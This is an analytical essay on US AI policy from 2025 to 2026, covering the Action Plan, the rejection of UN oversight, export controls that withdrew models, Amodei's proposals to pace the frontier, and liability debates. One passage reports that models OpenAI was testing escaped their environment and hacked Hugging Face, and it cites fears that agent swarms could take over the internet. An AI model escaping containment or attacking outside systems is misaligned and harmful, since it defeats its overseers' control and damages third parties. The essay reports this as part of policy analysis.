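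America's AI Action Plan includes a short passage on international bodies, naming the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and ICANN, which manages internet domain names. According to the plan, too many international efforts on AI have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan does not propose leaving any of these bodies. It calls on diplomats to use America's position in them to argue for innovation and "counter authoritarian influence".

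The claim about facial recognition has a real basis. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies including ZTE and Dahua were proposing standards for facial recognition and video surveillance at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. ITU standards are voluntary, but developing countries often adopt them as policy, so a company that writes one may gain customers as well as prestige. China intends to do more of this. Three days after the American plan, it announced a 13-point programme that would work through international standards organisations, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) from ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States.

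A company or country can propose a standard without controlling the body that adopts it. The ITU did not adopt New IP, Huawei's plan for a redesigned internet, after Western governments and engineers objected. An American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, replaced the ITU's Chinese secretary-general in 2023. The main international committee on AI standards, run jointly by ISO and IEC, held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, but the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides its secretariat.

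The claim fits the rest of the list much less well. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, and America and its allies wrote the G7's code of conduct. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* concludes that the administration objects more to regulation and unwelcome values than to Chinese influence. That seems right for the OECD and the G7. The concern about China is more reasonable at the UN, because China sponsored a 2024 resolution there on helping poorer countries develop AI and has won support by offering them training.

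Even where the danger is real, staying away makes it worse, because absent diplomats cannot amend a Chinese draft. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomes the plan's promise to counter China in these bodies. Keeping that promise requires staff, but the State Department had dismissed more than 1,300 employees less than two weeks before the plan came out.

### The American AI stack

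The administration's alternative to international rules was to sell other countries the American AI stack, meaning chips, cloud services, models, applications and the standards that go with them. Under an order Trump signed alongside the plan, groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals, and a group of agencies chaired by the secretary of state coordinates loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Buyers must meet American security requirements.

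Exporting American AI can achieve some of what a treaty would. A country whose hospitals and ministries run on American systems will tend to follow American technical standards, and Washington can attach conditions to the chips, such as a promise not to pass them to China. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the order aims to spread American governance models as well as products. Contracts also take much less time to negotiate than a text among 190 governments. But the buyer gets no vote on the conditions, and the arrangement doesn't limit what American developers may build.

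Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) makes this complaint on behalf of allies. It notes that a government worried about its independence can download an open Chinese model such as Qwen or DeepSeek and run it without signing a contract with an American supplier. The White House has responded by encouraging open American models too, which would also reduce the dependence that the export programme creates.

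The stack programme fits poorly with the Little Tech agenda because very few companies can supply chips, data centres and models together. The packages therefore favour Nvidia, the big cloud companies and the leading AI developers, though a start-up could join a group as a junior member. If the programme succeeds, it will give state-backed incumbents a large share of the world market. Verdon and Andreessen had both warned against that outcome when they discussed regulation.

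### Kratsios at the Security Council

On 24 September 2025 Kratsios presented the American position to the UN Security Council. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to exert central control over AI, he said, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He said that a good future depended on free citizens, cooperation between statesmen and the "sovereignty of nations", not on "bureaucratic management". He argued that overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He listed "so-called existential risk", along with social equity and climate catastrophism, among the "ideological fixations" that he said endanger progress.

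Kratsios, an American official, made an argument to other governments that was close to Verdon's about concentrated power, and he applied it very broadly. In August the UN General Assembly had created an independent scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue, which held its opening meeting in New York that week. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue lets governments talk, but neither can license a model or inspect a data centre. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, denied that such mechanisms were regulatory power grabs, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

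Others at the meeting did want the kind of rules Kratsios opposed. The secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for coherent global regulatory frameworks and a binding ban on weapons that kill without human control, as the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity* records. Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework covering AI development. A government that opposes such rules has some reason to object early, because UN discussions often come before treaties. But the United States could have opposed the rules and still welcomed the scientists.

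Kratsios then offered allies the means to build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology. That autumn, the United States repeated his rejection of central control in the General Assembly's disarmament committee and added that AI governance must respect national sovereignty. Nine months before Kratsios spoke, Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had made AI the subject of the signature event of the US presidency of the Security Council.

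The new policy had exceptions. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that he would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system, and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. The Action Plan also recommends working with allies so that other countries adopt checks on synthetic DNA orders. The plan allows for international rules on some dangerous uses of AI but rejects rules on AI development in general.

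### How much the tech right changed

The best evidence of influence is shared language and personnel. Andreessen and Horowitz describe "Little Tech" as their own term. Seven months after their essay on it, Vance used the term in Paris, promising "big tech, little tech" and everyone else a level playing field. By then, a former partner of theirs was working on AI in the White House. Broadband Breakfast's *The 'Little Tech Agenda' Becomes a Manifesto for Trump 2.0* called their essay a better guide to how Trump would govern than anything from his campaign. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, from Andreessen Horowitz, asked for a framework that would let start-ups compete and keep America ahead of China, and the final plan pursues both aims.

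Shared wording is weaker evidence of influence when many groups had been saying similar things. The administration received more than 10,000 comments on its plan. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* links the Paris speech to the older idea of "permissionless innovation", which free-market writers had promoted for a decade before the Little Tech Agenda. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, found that the speech also matched the goals of the Chamber, which represents many incumbents.

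Trump promised to repeal Biden's order seven months before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him, so investors did not buy the repeal. *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024) reported that the pair planned to give a significant amount to his campaign, but Horowitz later said he would also donate to groups supporting Kamala Harris. Musk, who had once signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development, spent far more, over $250 million. The money probably bought access, which matters when officials are choosing staff and filling in the details of a policy. Andreessen said he spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, in the weeks after the election.

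Trump's dislike of international bodies is a strong rival explanation. He told the General Assembly in 2018 that America rejected "the ideology of globalism", four years before Verdon announced e/acc. On the day he revoked Biden's AI order, he also began withdrawing from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and he announced the US exit from UNESCO the day before the Action Plan appeared. None of these decisions concerned start-ups. AP News' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025) gave a similar interpretation of the Paris speech. Trump would probably have rejected an international AI regulator even without the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

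Officials concerned with security opposed AI agreements for their own reasons. They saw AI as a military technology and doubted that China would keep an agreement or allow real inspections. Trump's first administration had restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, and Biden's had cut China off from advanced chips in 2022 but still signed declarations with it. Rubio had been one of the Senate's leading critics of Beijing. These officials would oppose a treaty on frontier AI whether or not it helped incumbents, but their views do not explain hostility to a scientific panel or a voluntary statement.

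The Action Plan also includes policies that a pure accelerationist would oppose. It calls for tighter enforcement of chip export controls and threatens allies with tariffs if they sell China what the US will not. It also proposes location verification in advanced chips, so that officials can tell whether the chips have reached a forbidden country. A treaty limiting compute would need much the same technology. Export controls let the government decide who may buy computing power, a kind of authority Verdon wanted to keep from the state.

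The investors pushed back with some success. In May 2025 the Commerce Department scrapped a Biden rule that Sacks had attacked, which would have capped chip sales to most of the world. About a week before the Action Plan came out, Nvidia said that the government would let it resume selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to satisfy the export controls. Sacks defended the decision, arguing that Chinese developers should depend on American technology. In December Trump approved sales of the stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. But he also imposed high tariffs and a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled workers, both of which many founders and investors disliked.

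The tech right's influence is probably clearest in the Trump administration's policy on open-weight models. The administration went beyond Biden's policy of monitoring these models and began to promote them, as Andreessen had urged since 2023. Trump had shown little interest in the subject, America First implies no obvious position on it, and a security official worried about China could easily have argued for restricting the models.

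## The policy under test in 2026

### What Washington voted against and what it signed

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the scientific panel on AI that it had created the previous August. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Many American allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

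Kratsios explained the policy the following week in Delhi, at the AI Impact Summit, the successor to the Paris meeting. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He told other governments not to join international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also complained that the UN's Global Dialogue, due to meet in Geneva in July, kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". The scientific panel fits neither of his two categories, because its reports could be useful to a government without binding it.

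Kratsios also repeated the argument about regulatory capture, saying that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and isolates developing countries. Yet one of the programmes he announced relies on industry to lead the writing of standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Large companies can spare more staff for this work than start-ups can, so the programme is at least as open to capture as a UN panel of scientists.

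The United States nevertheless endorsed the summit's declaration, after refusing to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. According to Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026), a Chinese account of the text, more than 80 countries signed at first, and the total later reached 91 countries and organisations, including China and Russia. The United States may have signed because it wanted India in Pax Silica, an American-led group that protects supplies of chips and minerals, which India joined during the summit. Legal force does not explain the change, since neither declaration was binding.

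In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a plan to use AI to speed up scientific discovery and give researchers more computing power, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). In November ten governments, including those of the United States and India, agreed to treat protecting technology supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The United States evidently accepts arrangements between states to steer AI, like these two, when the aim is to build more AI or to depend less on China.

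### Export controls on American models

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that Trump signed in June had promised only a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

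Export controls let the department require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology, such as an advanced chip or its blueprints, to foreigners. A model that people use over the internet reaches foreigners all the time, so the department can use the same power to shut it off. Outsiders cannot easily check whether officials treat all companies alike. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

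Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, argues that Trump has done what Andreessen and Horowitz accused Biden of doing. He cites the 2024 podcast on which they endorsed Trump, where Horowitz compared regulating AI early to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that does 500 miles an hour. Horowitz also recalled Trump telling them over dinner that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", and admired the simplicity of this view. Trump's belief that AI is scary could support withdrawing a model as easily as his insistence on winning supports deregulation.

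Masnick is right about the policy. Biden's order made developers report their tests and blocked no release, while Trump's officials took two models off the market. Masnick also writes that Andreessen and Horowitz responded with "crickets", and concludes that they had only ever wanted access to power. Their silence does not prove this, because he was writing 17 days after the Trump officials' order, and Andreessen, who sits on the president's science council, may have preferred to complain in private.

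But the June order does not fit the capture prediction. Under that prediction, an approval regime protects large companies from newcomers, and this one stopped two of the largest. Masnick also cites reports that officials were furious with Meta for refusing to let them vet its models. The episode fits Verdon's argument about concentrated power much better, because one authority decided whether people could use the most capable models and no international body was involved.

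Sacks had left his White House post in March but still co-chaired the science council. In July he attacked Anthropic over a different restriction, the idea of labelling Chinese open-weight models as products of intellectual property theft. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he said this would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open source, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He pointed to the American start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor, which had both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

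Sacks argued that a company can run such a model on its own servers and send no data back to China. That addresses spying through the servers, but not censorship or hidden flaws trained into the model. His suspicion of Anthropic is reasonable here, because a company that sells access to closed models gains when free ones become harder to use, whatever its motives. His argument also sets him apart from allies who see Chinese technology as the main danger.

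### Amodei's essay and the charge of a cartel

That same month OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down because of this incident and because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

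Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators the access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this and asked governments to require it of the others. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little sense in the pause others proposed in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks.

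Agreeing to slow down raises an antitrust problem. Competitors who agree to limit production normally count as a cartel, and a promise to improve their products more slowly looks similar. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies to slow down but stop asking for anything in return. He wrote that they should stop pretending the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop demanding an approval process. He added that if they did not want superintelligence, they could agree among themselves not to build it.

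But antitrust law might punish an agreement between them. Either company could slow down alone without that risk, but it would probably lose customers to the other. Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The court may well reject the claim, but the risk the companies cited is real. Altman weakened the case for a waiver, however, by saying that safety work need not wait for one.

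Others shared Sacks's suspicion, including some who want much more regulation than he does. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that the regulations Anthropic supports all favour Anthropic. He compares its outside evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accountants who approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He wants strict government regulation with heavy penalties.

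Whether a slowdown helps the leader depends on the rule. Suppose every company's models improve by 4 points a month on some scale of capability, and the leader is at 100 while a rival is at 88, three months behind. If a rule limits everyone to 2 points a month, the rival stays 12 points behind but now needs six months to cover that distance, which doubles the leader's head start. A temporary ceiling at 100 would instead let the rival, still improving by 4 points a month, draw level in three months. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage", which is true of the monthly limit but not of the ceiling.

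Altman and Elon Musk both supported Amodei's call, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). Their support is odd if the plan would lock in a competitor's lead. They may have expected to catch up under it, or they may have been worried about AI. Musk's position was not new, since he had signed the 2023 pause letter. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the fears overblown. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if the labs slowed down, so Huang's view fits his interests, as Amodei's may too.

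### Liability in place of approval

Sacks wanted to discipline AI companies through product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its defective products cause. No official has to judge a model in advance, so there is no permitting process for incumbents to capture and no need for an international body. Sacks also doubted that the danger called for more than this. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

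Liability works well for harms that a company can afford. For larger ones it gives too little reason for care, because nobody can collect more than the company is worth. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion:

Expected harm to everyone = 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

Expected loss to the developer = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

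The developer has a financial reason to spend up to $10 billion on removing the risk, but the damage would justify spending ten times as much. The largest labs could probably pay for the damage from the internet takeover that Amodei described, so liability might deter it if the victims could prove whose agents were responsible. Liability cannot deter a disaster that would leave no functioning courts.

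It also affects small companies in two opposite ways. A start-up with few assets has little to lose in court, so it has less reason to be careful unless the law makes it buy insurance. But a start-up that releases open-weight models might be held liable for what other people do with them. Andreessen's firm made a similar objection to California's SB 1047.

Constantin notes that Europe has made the same choice as Sacks, since from 9 December EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims need not prove negligence. But a government can impose liability alongside other rules. The EU also has the AI Act, which places duties on developers before anything goes wrong. The Future of Life Institute wants both liability and prior approval. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), asks every country to require licences before development and release, and to hold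 executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm.

### The United Nations and Xi's visit

On 21 September the UN's scientific panel warned that the safeguards on AI were "unravelling". Aguirre notes that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared the same day that humans must keep control of AI. Roytburg reports that the leaders of more than 20 countries, mostly European, were urging binding safety measures, and that neither the United States nor China supported them.

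Trump addressed the General Assembly the next day and called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme". He said the people who had warned about global warming were now saying that AI would "kill us all". In an earlier post on his social network, he had called the existential threat a "hoax", written that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, and boasted of his administration's "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Trump evidently does not object to that power, though Verdon's objection to central control applies to it as well.

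On 23 September Altman and Amodei told the Security Council nearly the opposite, at a session France had organised. Altman said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He asked for international standards, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for companies and governments to share them. Amodei said the risks were bigger than any one company. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models since calling for a slower pace.

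Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also testified. According to Aguirre, all three men called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Delangue is hard to fit into the capture story because his company depends on open models, which a licensing regime would threaten, and it had been OpenAI's victim two months earlier. The requests were also mild, since common tests and incident reports would add some costs but would not stop a newcomer from building anything. Altman was asking for less than he had in 2023, when he wanted a licensing agency and international inspectors.

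Xi Jinping was in Washington later that week. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control. Though small, the channel is an agreement between states about AI risks, and Trump made it within days of his speech. It was easier to reach than a limit on AI development because neither side gains much by cheating on a hotline, so neither needs inspectors.

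### An accord with six companies

On 29 September Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he now preferred for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei said it was only "a start". Sacks was satisfied that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

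The accord looks more like the "government backed AI cartel" that Verdon feared than anything proposed at the UN that month. A president and six very large companies agreed on terms for the whole industry, and no start-up signed. "Cartel" is still too strong, since the accord keeps nobody out of the market. But it may have suited the signatories to write their own rules and put off stricter ones. Andreessen's version of the capture argument focuses on incumbents' role in promoting regulation and tends to leave out what they can gain from its absence.

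Amodei kept asking for stricter rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes an American law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of frontier development. Anthropic had already begun to follow parts of this voluntarily, so the law would require fewer changes from it than from a rival that had not, which fits the capture prediction. But Amodei kept asking for stricter rules even after a voluntary deal had given Anthropic a comfortable alternative to legislation, which fits the prediction less well. He also wants to keep export controls on China, which Nvidia has strong commercial reasons to dislike, so large AI companies do not share a single interest in regulation.

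### Early December

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which captures how badly a model predicts text:

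Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words (strictly, word fragments) in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the one that came next. A model that always assigns the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He said a limit on perplexity would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This can make the model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

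Limits of this kind would let slower companies catch up while the leader waited, so the limits would not simply protect the leader. But someone has to decide whether a lab's safeguards are adequate. If the labs decide for one another, established companies will judge newcomers, and if a government decides, the result is an approval regime. Three major bills in Congress would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law by 4 December.

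Britain wants to start with principles agreed between states. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Altman and Amodei had asked the Security Council for some of the same things. The G20 normally works by consensus, which would give Trump a veto, but the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 while the United States boycotted the summit.
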